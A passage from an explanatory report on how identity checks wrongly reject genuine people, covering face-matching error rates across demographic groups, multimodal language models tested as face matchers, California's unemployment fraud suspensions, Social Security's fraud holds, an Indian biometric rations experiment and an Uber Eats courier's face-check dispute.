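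Old portraits also cause false rejections, and they affect some age groups more than others. In slides from June 2026, Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, named very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining sources of error (*Face Recognition*, 2026). One algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for travellers first photographed ten years earlier. It missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose first photo dated from their early teens. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60.

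Searching a large gallery is harder than comparing a selfie with one portrait, so these percentages are too high for an identity check. But a young adult whose document photo dates from their teens should still be more likely to fail than a 45-year-old whose photo is equally old.

Newer algorithms are much better at recognising people as they age. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Organisations that never update their software keep rejecting people whom current software would accept.

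### Training data and lookalikes

False matches have different causes from false rejections. Their rates vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, because the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups than from others. NIST names anatomical similarity as the main reason, and notes that the problem can occur when a group is under-represented in the training images. For example, an algorithm trained on few images of East African women may give high similarity scores to photos of two different women from that group.

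Public concern about these gaps goes back to two studies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups, but identity checks don't involve guessing gender. In 2019 NIST measured accuracy by sex, age, and race or country of birth. According to Geradts's summary, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and in many algorithms they were highest for West African, East African, East Asian and South Asian faces. Vendors have since replaced most of those algorithms.

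Differences between groups have persisted as algorithms have been replaced. Grother gives false match rates for one algorithm with a threshold meant to accept three impostors in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was once in 1,600 for two men born in Vietnam and once in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana, roughly 15 times the Polish rate.

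Geradts also found that better accuracy does not remove the differences between groups. He tested eight matchers on 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups, shown in passport photos, everyday scenes and simulated surveillance images. The groups barely differed on passport photos. On surveillance stills and video, false matches occurred at two to three times the average rate for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and almost never for European ones. The newest matcher was the most accurate on everyday scenes and surveillance stills but had the largest gap between groups on video.

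Biases in the image generators could have produced these results. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. With a second generator, the measured effect was about half as large. He therefore repeated the test on two collections of real faces, where white faces again had by far the lowest false match rate, at 0.13 to 0.17 times the average. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size depends on the images used.

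Image quality varies between identity checks. A selfie taken in daylight and a modern licence are close to passport quality, while a dim selfie and a worn card are not. Rejection rates may therefore differ little between groups when applicants have good phones and new documents, and much more when they have poor phones and worn documents.

### Why the two errors can move in opposite directions

A group with more false matches can have fewer false rejections. Suppose a matcher accepts pairs of photos that score at least 0.64, and each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. In hypothetical group A, two photos of the same person score 0.80 on average and photos of two different people score 0.40. In hypothetical group B, every pair scores 0.08 higher. The matcher would then reject about 2.3% of same-person pairs in group A and 0.1% in group B, but it would accept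 about 0.1% of different-person pairs in group A and 2.3% in group B.

| Group | Average same-person score | Average different-person score | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| B, with badly lit selfies | 0.76 | 0.48 | 6.7% | 2.3% |

Members of group B are rejected less often than members of group A, but they are more exposed to identity theft because their impersonators also pass the check more easily. In the last row, bad light lowers the same-person scores by 0.12 and doesn't change the different-person scores. Group B then has higher rates of both false rejection and false acceptance than group A.

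Wombat's low rejection rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander volunteers would fit the second row, because many algorithms have had high false match rates for Asian faces. Dingo's high rate for Black volunteers would fit the third. Neither explanation is proven, because Fatima and colleagues published no false acceptance rates and other steps could have produced both results. Wombat's apparent advantage for one group might be weaker protection against impostors, and a buyer would need the false match rates for that group to find out.

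NIST publishes false matches and false non-matches in separate tables. The false match table is based on pairs of good portraits of people with the same sex, age group and region of birth, and gives ratios between regions, between women and men, and between people over 65 and young adults. The false non-match table, the summary most relevant to false rejections, is based on comparisons of medium-quality airport entry photos with good portraits. It breaks results down only by region of birth, so it has no figures for age, sex or skin tone, and it includes no selfies or licence portraits.

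Its ratios can also mislead without the underlying rejection rates. If an algorithm wrongly rejects 0.1% of people from one region and 0.4% from another, the ratio is four, but the difference is three people in a thousand. Dingo's ratio between Black volunteers and everyone else may have been as low as 1.5, but the difference was about seven extra rejections per hundred people.

Adjusting each score can narrow the gaps between groups without setting a separate threshold for each. In the method Geradts tested, software compares a photo with 600 faces of mixed origin and uses the 100 highest scores to judge how readily that face resembles strangers. It needs no information about anyone's race. On the simulated video, the method cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group false match rates from 33 to 12, and the false non-match rate fell from 53% to 30%. It did not narrow the difference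 between women and men. When Geradts combined it with a scale developed on synthetic faces and applied it to real surveillance images, 4% to 7% of different-person pairs were scored as evidence for a match. The method needs testing in identity checks before anyone uses it there.

### Language models as face matchers

General-purpose AI models that accept images can compare faces, but their group differences do not follow the familiar pattern. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) gave nine open models pairs of faces and asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both showed the same person. They excluded one model that gave only two different answers.

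The other eight models were tested on two standard collections of photos and compared by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. White faces had the highest rate in five of the eight models on the first collection, and African faces had the highest rate in all eight on the second. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate of the eight and the only one trained specially on faces, had an equal error rate of 35% for African faces and 21% for Asian faces on the second collection.

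Every model did worse on the second collection, partly because it had fewer images per person. The first collection had about 20 images or video frames on each side of a comparison, so the models' scores could average out, while the second had fewer than four. An identity check usually compares one selfie with one small portrait, so the second collection is more like a real check.

Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates on the second collection, but its equal error rate was 49%, about the same as tossing a coin. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a model will look fair if it cannot tell people apart, because it does badly for everyone. Hedgehog has the same problem in a milder form, so a group comparison is useful only alongside the overall error rate.

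These models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, and far less accurate than dedicated face-matching software. Their error rates are a poor guide to today's largest models. A gatekeeper that plans to use any such model for face verification would still have to measure group differences in that model, because results from conventional matchers do not predict them.

### People whom the averages miss

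A small group can fail most of the time without much effect on any published rate. Suppose 1% of applicants are blind, and a check rejects 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is 10.6%. In a study the size of GSA's, about 40 volunteers would be blind, too few to learn much from the margin-based test. GSA's published analysis also did not compare disabled volunteers with others.

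Blind applicants face difficulty before any matching begins, because they have to fit a card inside a frame on the screen, hold it clear of glare and then centre their own face. If the app gives only visual prompts, they cannot tell what went wrong. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, makes the general point that even a highly accurate system is inaccessible if people cannot provide a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure. A sighted helper can solve both problems, but the applicant then depends on someone who will see their documents.

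The matcher is often more tolerant of imperfect photos than the app is. Grother reports that current algorithms found his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million people even when the search photo showed him in full profile. An off-centre selfie from a blind applicant might well be good enough to match, but an app that requires a centred face will never take it. Loosening the capture rules could admit more people, though the liveness check would have to work on those images too.

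Other disabilities cause trouble at other steps. A person with a tremor may produce only blurred photos, and someone with facial paralysis may be unable to blink or smile on request for an active liveness check. Surgery or an injury can change a face so much that it no longer resembles the document portrait. None of the large tests gives rejection rates for these groups.

The age bands used in the statistics are too broad to be of much use for older applicants. The oldest band in the GSA study starts at 51, so a healthy 52-year-old and an 88-year-old with poor eyesight are in the same group. If people in their eighties fail often and people in their fifties rarely do, the average for the band can look normal. DHS found extra errors among people over 60 in some combinations when selfies were uncontrolled, which is a reason to examine older age groups separately.

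People with cheap phones are largely missing from the evidence. DHS ran its 2025 Rally on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Howard and colleagues used the same three phones in their liveness tests, and none of them is a budget model. A low-end phone with a weaker camera would probably do worse in bad light, but no one has published a measurement of how much worse.

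GSA may already have the data to show whether poorer applicants fail more often, and whether their phones are the reason. Volunteers in its study used their own phones, and the study recorded camera resolution, operating system, household income and education. The 2024 paper did not break down its results by phone or income. Doing so might also explain part of the race gap, if volunteers in some groups had older phones than others.

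A recent name change affects the record lookup, which the published rates leave out. Suppose Rosa marries and updates her licence, but her Social Security record still has her old surname. Her document is genuine and her face matches it, but the lookup returns a partial match or no record. Where women change their surname at marriage more often than men do, this kind of failure will affect more women than men, and a test of face matching would not detect it.

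Some people have no document that the identity check accepts. The GSA study covered cards issued by states and territories, so its rate for American Indian volunteers does not show what would happen to someone whose only identification is a tribal card. People with no card at all could not have taken part, so they could not have lowered any product's score.

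## What have wrong rejections cost people claiming public benefits?

At the start of 2021, California stopped unemployment payments on about 1.1 million claims that a fraud screen had flagged. It later confirmed that 600,000 of them were legitimate, but those claimants had already gone several weeks without the money. The state was responding to unprecedented fraud, and the best American study of identity checks suggests that they do stop such fraud. The trade-off between stopping fraud and delaying legitimate payments still matters because state agencies have greatly expanded identity checks and other fraud tools since the pandemic, according to a national survey in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026).

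### The fraud in California

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) runs the state's unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a worker's wages after a job loss. In spring 2020 EDD also had to start paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary federal benefit for self-employed people and others outside the regular scheme. The new benefit was easy to steal because self-employed people have no employer to confirm that they have lost work. EDD also backdated claims automatically, so a thief with a stolen name and social security number could collect months of benefits at once.

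California's Employment Development Department (EDD) paid out $111 billion between March and December 2020, and about $10.4 billion of it went to claims that EDD later decided might be fraudulent, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). More than 1,700 claims used the same address. EDD paid about $810 million on claims in the names of some 45,000 prisoners.

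EDD also removed one of its own alerts, which stopped payment while staff checked a claimant's identity. Managers wrongly believed that other controls would still block the money. Over about four months, EDD paid roughly 170,000 claims that the alert would have held back. It later confirmed the identity of 93,000 of these claimants (55%), who had received $490 million. It could not confirm the identity of the other 77,000, who had received more than $1 billion.

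The $10.4 billion could be too low or too high. The California State Auditor expected it to grow, because EDD was still waiting for identity documents from 1.2 million claimants to whom it had already paid $19.5 billion. But the figure may also include legitimate claims, because EDD disqualified people who did not satisfactorily answer its request for documents. EDD regarded claims that lapsed without an answer as fraud it had successfully deterred, and in its reply to the auditor it described 1.6 million claims it had stopped before payment as fraudulent. The auditor noted that some claimants may have had good reasons not to answer, and that EDD did not know how many.

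California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, was more sceptical about fraud in the regular state programme. Its report *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) put 94% of the suspected fraud in the temporary federal programmes. EDD suspected another $1.3 billion of fraud in state benefits, but the office thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million. Many claimants had already used up their benefits when EDD wrote to them, so they had little reason to reply. Others may have given up after failing to get their documents through.

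### The frozen cards

EDD paid most benefits onto debit cards issued by Bank of America. In September 2020 the bank gave EDD a list of more than 309,000 accounts that it believed were fraudulent. EDD agreed on 271,000 of them and added 73,000 of its own, and the bank froze all 344,000. A card freeze is harsher than a stopped claim because it also locks up money the claimant has already received. Council (2020) reported on a father who could not collect his children as planned because he had no access to his benefits.

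After a public outcry, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 cards. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and insisted that EDD verify each person first. EDD had no plan for doing that. A consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts low-risk for fraud, but by 10 December EDD had verified only about 7,500 people.

Two months later the figure was about 16,000, or 5% of the cards, according to a letter from EDD's director, Rita Saenz, to a state legislator (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, 2021). EDD suspected that the other 334,000 were fraudulent. Even if everyone who had confirmed their identity came from the low-risk group, at least 56,000 of the suspected cards must have belonged to that group.

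From autumn 2020, Bank of America relied solely on an automated filter to investigate cardholders' reports of errors on their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would wrongly dismiss such reports, and that the filter led the bank to freeze accounts by mistake. Someone who reported that a thief had used their card could therefore lose access to their benefits. The penalties came to $225 million, with hundreds of millions more expected in redress, according to the bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

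Elaine Howle, the auditor who investigated EDD, later told CalMatters (2023) that the department had behaved "almost like a pendulum", first leaving itself open to fraud and then freezing accounts in alarm.

### The New Year suspensions

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million pandemic claims. Around 1 January it suspended 1.4 million of them and asked about 1.1 million of the claimants to verify their identity, mainly through ID.me, a commercial service that compares a photographed document with a selfie. The Legislative Analyst's Office counts only the 1.1 million in its 2022 report.

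The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) reports that EDD did not begin sending notices until 6 January, after payments had stopped, and that the criteria for flagging a claim were unclear even to the office's analysts. ABC7 reported that claimants at first had ten days to prove their identity. The rush overwhelmed the verification system, and EDD extended the deadline to 30 days. By late January hundreds of thousands of people had been without benefits for at least a month, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. The station also reported that one family lost its car after a freeze. Jessica Choksey, a single mother in San Diego, told ABC7 that she did not know how she would get through the rest of January.

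EDD published a snapshot on 18 February. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives these figures for the 1.1 million people whom EDD had asked to verify:

| Status in mid-February 2021 | People |
|---|---|
| Had verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Had never opened the email asking them to verify | 454,000 |
| Had given up or could not verify | 71,000 |
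| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
| Had started but not finished | 10,000 |

The categories add up to just over a million, so the list leaves out roughly 90,000 people. EDD's letter to the legislator has almost the same numbers, with 415,848 people cleared and 450,543 emails unopened.

An unopened email is poor evidence of fraud. A thief who files hundreds of claims may never check the inboxes, but a genuine claimant may also miss a message that goes to spam or an old address, and one who had found a job by January had less reason to look.

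Treating every unverified claim as fraud in mid-February would have put the fraudulent share of flagged claims at 63%. By the time the Legislative Analyst's Office reported, 600,000 claimants had proved their identity, so at most about 45% of the flagged claims could have been fraudulent. If the two counts are comparable, about 184,000 genuine claimants verified their identity only after mid-February, more than six weeks after EDD stopped their payments.

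### What the 600,000 measures

The claimants behind 600,000 of the flagged claims later passed identity verification. That is roughly the minimum number of genuine claims that EDD stopped, although a few impostors may have fooled the verification service. The other 500,000 or so claimants include fraudsters and people who never saw the message, could not complete the check or no longer needed the money, but nobody knows how many are in each group.

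The figure does not show that 600,000 people were entitled to benefits, because ID.me checked their identities, not whether they had lost their jobs. The stopped claims still count as false rejections because EDD stopped them over doubts about the claimants' identities.

More than half of the flagged claims proved genuine, but that share is not the false rejection rate, because it also depends on how common fraud was. If the consultant missed no fraud and all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent, the review covered about 9.5 million genuine claims and EDD wrongly stopped 6% of them. The rate would be higher if the consultant missed any fraud or if any of the unconfirmed claims were genuine.

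EDD told the legislator that it could not calculate the unpaid benefits for the 600,000 people, because it did not know who would have qualified each week. Congress had just added $300 a week to every unemployment payment, so if all 600,000 people qualified for the supplement, three weeks without it would have delayed roughly $540 million, not counting their basic benefits.

The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested in 2021 that EDD could have warned people and given them three weeks to verify before it stopped paying. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent, three more weeks of the supplement would have paid fraudsters $450 million. The state would probably never have recovered most of that money, while genuine claimants could hope to get their delayed payments eventually. But a family that cannot pay January's rent may lose its home before the back payment arrives.

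### Claims lost over paperwork

EDD made its largest set of rejections by post, asking for more documents when an application did not match government records. A small discrepancy was enough, such as a middle initial on the form and a full middle name on the driving licence. EDD diverted about 40% of all applications to manual processing, partly because of this strict standard.

During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) disqualified 3.4 million unemployment claims, about one in four, on the grounds that the worker had not responded to requests for information. Almost all of these cases involved identity documents that the worker did not send or that EDD could not process in time. Meanwhile, each EDD field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff.

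About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of cases. That makes about 156,000 wrong disqualifications, or nearly 5% of the 3.4 million total. The true share is probably much higher, because few discouraged claimants appeal. The 78% rate shouldn't be applied to all 3.4 million, though, because few fraudsters appeal and people with good cases are the most likely to.

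The legislature did not see these numbers at the time. It had ordered weekly reports on how many people EDD found ineligible, and EDD reported a total of 705,000 up to June 2021. EDD left out the procedural disqualifications, reasoning that those claimants had broken a procedural rule rather than an eligibility rule.

ID.me helped many applicants. LAist reported that a companion state audit found more than 90% of applications now went through automatically. The same audit found that 20% of the people who tried to use ID.me could not verify their identity with it. Some of them must have been impostors, so the false rejection rate was below 20%, though how far below is unknown.

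### Social Security's three-day hold

California overreacted to fraud that plainly existed, but the Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement, survivors' and disability benefits, slowed down claims to look for fraud and found hardly any. On 14 April 2025 it announced new anti-fraud checks on claims made by telephone, which it said would protect beneficiaries (Social Security Administration, 2025). Staff held each retirement, survivor's or dependant's claim for three days while software looked for signs of fraud. Anyone the software flagged had to visit an office and prove their identity in person.

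Officials had claimed that fraud was widespread. One of them, Moghaddassi, said on television that 40% of the agency's calls came from fraudsters (Fortune, 2025).

According to the agency's own memo of May 2025, the holds had cut offices' timely processing by 25%, and staff had found no flagged claim with a high probability of fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), however, reported that two of more than 110,000 telephone claims had a high probability of fraud, and that the software had flagged fewer than 1% of claims as even potentially fraudulent.

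The two accounts probably draw on different versions of the agency's findings. Government Executive added that the two claims "aren't guaranteed" to be fraudulent, so both numbers could be right if the claims looked highly suspicious at first but not after a closer look. The difference hardly matters for policy, because at most one claim in 55,000 looked like probable fraud. If the software flagged close to 1% of claims, about 1,100 people had to travel to an office, and probably no more than two of them had made fraudulent claims.

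Software that finds no fraud may be bad at detecting it, and thieves who read about the new checks may have stayed away. But other evidence also suggests that fraud was rare. All of the agency's improper payments, including its own mistakes, come to 0.3% of what it pays in old-age, survivors' and disability benefits, and fraud is a small part of that.

The agency dropped the hold on 17 May, about a month after it began. An official told AARP, the organisation for older Americans, that the agency would still screen every telephone claim, using narrower criteria. The backlog of retirement claims had by then reached nearly 575,000, CNN's Luhby reported. The agency was also cutting staff, so the hold can explain only part of the backlog. People can apply for retirement benefits months before they want them to start, so many who waited lost no income. The delay mattered more to people who needed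 the money at once, such as the newly widowed.

The agency had better grounds for concern about changes of bank details, because reports of thieves trying to redirect pensioners' payments to their own accounts had risen since 2023. New checks on telephone requests flagged more than 20,000 social security numbers in about four weeks. Up to 72% of the people affected did not try again, which the agency called a strong sign that many of the requests were not legitimate. It estimated that the checks had saved $19.9 million.

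EDD reasoned the same way. Nextgov/FCW noted that the people who did not try again could be fraudsters or genuine people who gave up, so the savings estimate depends on what the agency assumed about them. If the 72% figure is right, more than 5,000 people did try again, and the agency did not report how many of them were genuine.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested stopping payments and listening for complaints, because "whoever screams is the one stealing". EDD, by contrast, treated the people who stayed silent as the thieves. Some genuine claimants complain and others stay silent, so neither test can replace checking the identities of a sample of rejected people.

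### Evidence that identity checks work

The best evidence for identity checks comes from Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*. They studied 35 million debit card transactions between January 2019 and September 2021 and concluded that checks cut payments to suspicious cards by 27% and left other cards largely unaffected.

Card data do not show who is a thief, so the researchers sorted cards by behaviour. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups similar items without needing examples of each group. Starting with 84,310 cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits, they proceeded in stages:

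1. They separated the cards that had received unusually large total benefits, about 23% of them, from the rest.
2. Among these high-benefit cards, they picked out those that took an unusually large share of their spending in cash, and those that spent heavily on things like alcohol, gambling and restaurants.
3. Among the remaining high-benefit cards, they picked out those that were also receiving wages.
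4. They put all the other cards, including every low-benefit card, into a control group.

The suspicious cards are those with both large benefits and heavy cash withdrawals. Cash withdrawals made up 55% to 61% of spending on these cards, compared with 18% in the control group. The fastest withdrawals came an average of 14 hours after a payment arrived.

Three patterns suggest this grouping captures real theft. Suspicious cards were more common in areas where more people had reported identity theft. Payments to them followed the job market less closely than payments to the control group did. In four states where the researchers could separate the two programmes, suspicious cards received 20% of the pandemic benefit, which was easier to defraud, and 13.3% of regular unemployment benefits.

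By September 2021, 23 of the 41 states in the study had brought in identity checks, at different times. Most used a vendor such as ID.me, which also offered a video call to people who failed the automated check. The researchers compared the change in payments after a state adopted checks with the change over the same months in states without them, a method called difference-in-differences. For each group of cards they estimated:

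log(payments) = β × (checks in force) + γ × (pandemic benefit ended) + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once. β then measures the effect of the checks, provided that payments in both sets of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. For suspicious cards, β was −0.312, a 27% fall in payments.

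The study reports a standard error for each estimate, from which one can calculate the range of effects that the data allow:

| Group of cards | Estimated change in payments | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | −27% | −42% to −7% |
| Control | +5% | −27% to +50% |
| Wages at the same time | −11% | −40% to +32% |
| Heavy discretionary spending | +2% | −31% to +50% |

The fall in payments to suspicious cards is well supported. It began as soon as states adopted the checks, with no sign of a fall beforehand. It held up under two alternative statistical methods and when the researchers grouped cards using only their behaviour before the checks began. They found no effect in one test, which included months in which a state paid nothing to any suspicious card. Most months were like that in several small states, and when the researchers excluded those states, the result was close to the original.

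The evidence that other claimants lost nothing is much weaker. The best estimate for the control group is a small rise in payments, but the range is so wide that a loss of a quarter of all payments would also fit the data. The study would probably have missed it if checks had permanently shut out 10% of genuine claimants, about the share that the best complete product in the GSA study rejected on a single try.

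The researchers also found in Department of Labor data that new claims fell after states adopted identity checks. Thieves may have stopped applying, but genuine claimants may have stopped too, and it's impossible to tell from the number of claims alone how much of the drop came from each group.

### The savings and the missing cost

Khetan and colleagues estimate that the checks saved $1.8 billion in the states that adopted them. Those states had been paying $8.9 billion a month in benefits, checks were in force for an average of 5.7 months, and suspicious cards had been taking 13.2% of the money:

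$8.9 billion × 5.7 × 0.132 × 0.27 = $1.8 billion

The researchers estimate that if every state had used checks from March 2020, the saving would have been about $9 billion. This assumes that the 27% would have held in every state throughout, and that card payments are typical of all benefits, although only about a third of benefits go onto cards. The researchers call these strong assumptions.

The calculation sets two costs against the savings. ID.me's contracts with state agencies came to less than $60 million, and 30 million applications, at 15 minutes each and $25 an hour, would take $187.5 million of applicants' time. The calculation omits the losses of genuine people who were denied their benefits. The average card in the sample received about $10,100, so if the checks had permanently shut out just 1% of 30 million applicants, all of them genuine, those people would have lost about $3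 billion, a third of the largest savings estimate. The 1% is hypothetical, as no one has measured the real figure.

Some of the suspicious cards may belong to genuine claimants. The researchers acknowledge that several people may share one card. A laid-off worker who has no bank account, has been out of work for a long time and usually pays in cash also looks much like a thief to the algorithm. If a check wrongly rejected such a worker, the lost payments would be counted in the study's 27% fall, and therefore as a saving.

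This group could be large, judging by California's figures. EDD suspected fraud in $1.3 billion of the $35 billion it paid in regular state benefits, less than 4%, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thought that estimate was too high. In the four states where Khetan and colleagues could measure the share, suspicious cards received 13.3% of regular benefits. The states and methods differ, but genuine claimants who like cash may account for some of the gap.

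The sample leaves out people whom a check turned away at the start, because it includes only cards that had received $1,000. Their absence could appear only as lower payments to the control group, and that difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

An experiment in India shows how an average can hide large losses among a small group. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the public distribution system, which sells heavily subsidised grain through local ration shops, in the eastern state of Jharkhand. The state government wanted customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint matched against Aadhaar, India's national biometric database. It agreed to introduce the requirement in a random order across 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district), with 87 in the treatment group and 45 in the control group.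 The programme served about 15 million people.

The researchers surveyed households about the grain they had received and compared the answers with the amounts the government had supplied. The difference is called leakage, and much of it is grain that shopkeepers divert and sell.

On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money collecting it. But the value of rations fell by about 10% for the nearly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment. Averaged over all households, the loss was a little over 2%, far too small for the debit card study to have detected.

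The government later began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop's records showed grain left over, it received less the next month. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did households' rations, because some shopkeepers no longer had the grain shown in their records and passed the shortage on to customers. This change was not part of the random design, so the evidence for its effects is weaker.

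The experiment is the most reliable of these studies because the order in which blocks started was random. Its results may not apply directly to American unemployment benefits, where the main threat was strangers using stolen identities. In Jharkhand, shopkeepers were often the ones stealing, and checking customers' fingerprints does little to stop them.

India has since extended biometric checks from fingerprints to faces. Pensioners can use a face scan on a phone to prove each year that they are still alive. In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made face verification compulsory for mothers collecting take-home food from village childcare centres. Face checks avoid the problem of fingerprints worn smooth by manual work, but American tests found that they have problems with cameras, lighting and old photos. The Jharkhand experiment cannot show how many eligible mothers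 a face check turns away.

### Who paid

| Who | California | Social Security | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Weeks without benefits for at least 600,000; locked cards | Three-day waits; office visits for those flagged | Costlier collection; rations down about 10% for households without a linked number |
| Relatives | Children and partners who lived on the benefit | Widows, widowers and dependants with claims of their own | Everyone who ate from the household's ration |
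| Local offices | Unopened mail and a long queue of identity checks | Timely processing down 25% | Shops had to run the fingerprint devices |
| Taxpayers | About $10.4 billion in suspect payments identified by the end of 2020, plus the cost of checking | Staff time spent on almost no fraud | The cost of the system, with no fall in leakage at first |
| Identity theft victims | Tax bills and repayment demands for money they never had | Pensioners whose payments thieves redirect | Not the main problem |

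By February 2021, EDD had 481 people verifying identity documents and acting on claims, including 165 borrowed from other work. According to CalMatters, the bank said it lost $178 million on the card contract in 2020 through fraud and extra call centre costs. Federal taxpayers bore most of the direct fraud losses because the federal government paid for all of the pandemic benefit.

Checks that were too loose harmed identity theft victims. Some learned of the theft only when they received a tax form for benefits a stranger had collected, or a demand to pay the money back. They could report it to EDD, which had assigned one employee to read the reports. That position became vacant in July 2020, and in September more than 1,000 reports were arriving every day. From April to October, EDD responded to fewer than 2% of the reports it received online.

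Other victims found out when they lost their own jobs and applied for benefits. EDD had already accepted a thief's claim in their name, so their own claims could not go through until EDD had verified their identity by hand and stopped the false claim.

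## What do wrong rejections cost workers, bank customers and users of online services?

Private companies run most identity checks outside the benefits system, and a wrong rejection can mean anything from a minute's annoyance to several months' lost pay. Couriers and ride-hailing drivers lose money fastest, because they have to keep passing the check to keep working. Court papers and surveys document their cases better than anyone else's. Banks, websites and AI companies can count the people they turn away, but they seldom publish how many of those people were genuine.

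### Selfie checks at work

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms verify workers when they sign up, then ask for selfies from time to time to confirm that the same person is still using the account. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* found food delivery drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts to get round background checks. Software or a human reviewer compares each selfie with the worker's profile photo. A worker who fails the check can lose access to the app, and all income from that company, on the same day.

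Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022), a preliminary judgment, sets out both sides' versions of how he lost his account. According to Manjang, Uber emailed him at 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021 to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Shortly before midnight, Uber sent a second message saying he had failed the face check. Manjang denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm seemed racist, and asked for a person to look at his photos. By 11 the next morning, Uber had confirmed its decision twice, citing continued mismatches, and told him not to expect a phone call.

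Uber told the tribunal that no software had rejected him. Couriers could choose whether a computer or people checked their selfies, and three people reviewed any selfie the computer failed. A courier who chose human review failed if at least two of three reviewers decided that the selfie did not match. After a first failure, Uber asked whether the courier had been using a substitute, another person working on the account whom the courier had to register. Uber closed the account after any later failure, but the courier could appeal.

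According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He passed all 36 that he sent to the software and six of the seven that he sent to human reviewers. After the one failed selfie, on 1 December 2020, Uber asked him to register a substitute. He did not, and the company recorded a first failure. In late April 2021 someone tried four times to log in to his account, at times and places that suggested more than one user, and Uber closed it.

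Uber reopened the account on 16 September, 139 days later. It had tried to review the December selfie but could no longer view it for privacy reasons, so it decided that it could not confirm the failure. Uber later recovered the photo and concluded that it was dark but probably did show Manjang.

Poor handling of Manjang's complaint caused much of the delay. Support staff sent it to the wrong team, had no access to the face check records and gave him standard replies. Nobody told him when the account reopened. Uber examined the case closely only after the press reported that he planned to sue.

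The two sides also disagreed about how often Uber had checked him. Forty-three checks in 229 days is about one every five days, but Manjang had complained of having to take photos several times a day. His union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, called the number of requests racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. James Farrar, director of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, alleged in a statement published by the union that Uber had singled Manjang out for extra checks because of his ethnicity.

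Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, but the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, from the British equality regulator that helped to fund the case, reports that a second hearing in 2023 largely confirmed the refusal. Uber settled before the 17-day final hearing scheduled for November 2024, so the tribunal never decided the claim. In The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*, the company maintained that automated face verification was not the reason the courier had lost access.

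The case is therefore weak evidence that the face matcher was biased, but much better evidence of how hard it can be for a worker to recover from a wrong rejection. Even by Uber's account, its reviewers had rejected a genuine worker, and he needed a union, lawyers and a regulator to find out why.

### What other drivers report

In 2021 another union, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, alleged that Uber's algorithm was five times more likely to lead to darker-skinned workers losing their accounts. It also said that hundreds of drivers and couriers had lost their livelihoods, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). Testing the first claim would require Uber's records of failures by skin tone. Fewer cases are documented. At least 35 British drivers claimed that year that Uber had wrongly closed their accounts, according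 to MIT Technology Review's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022).

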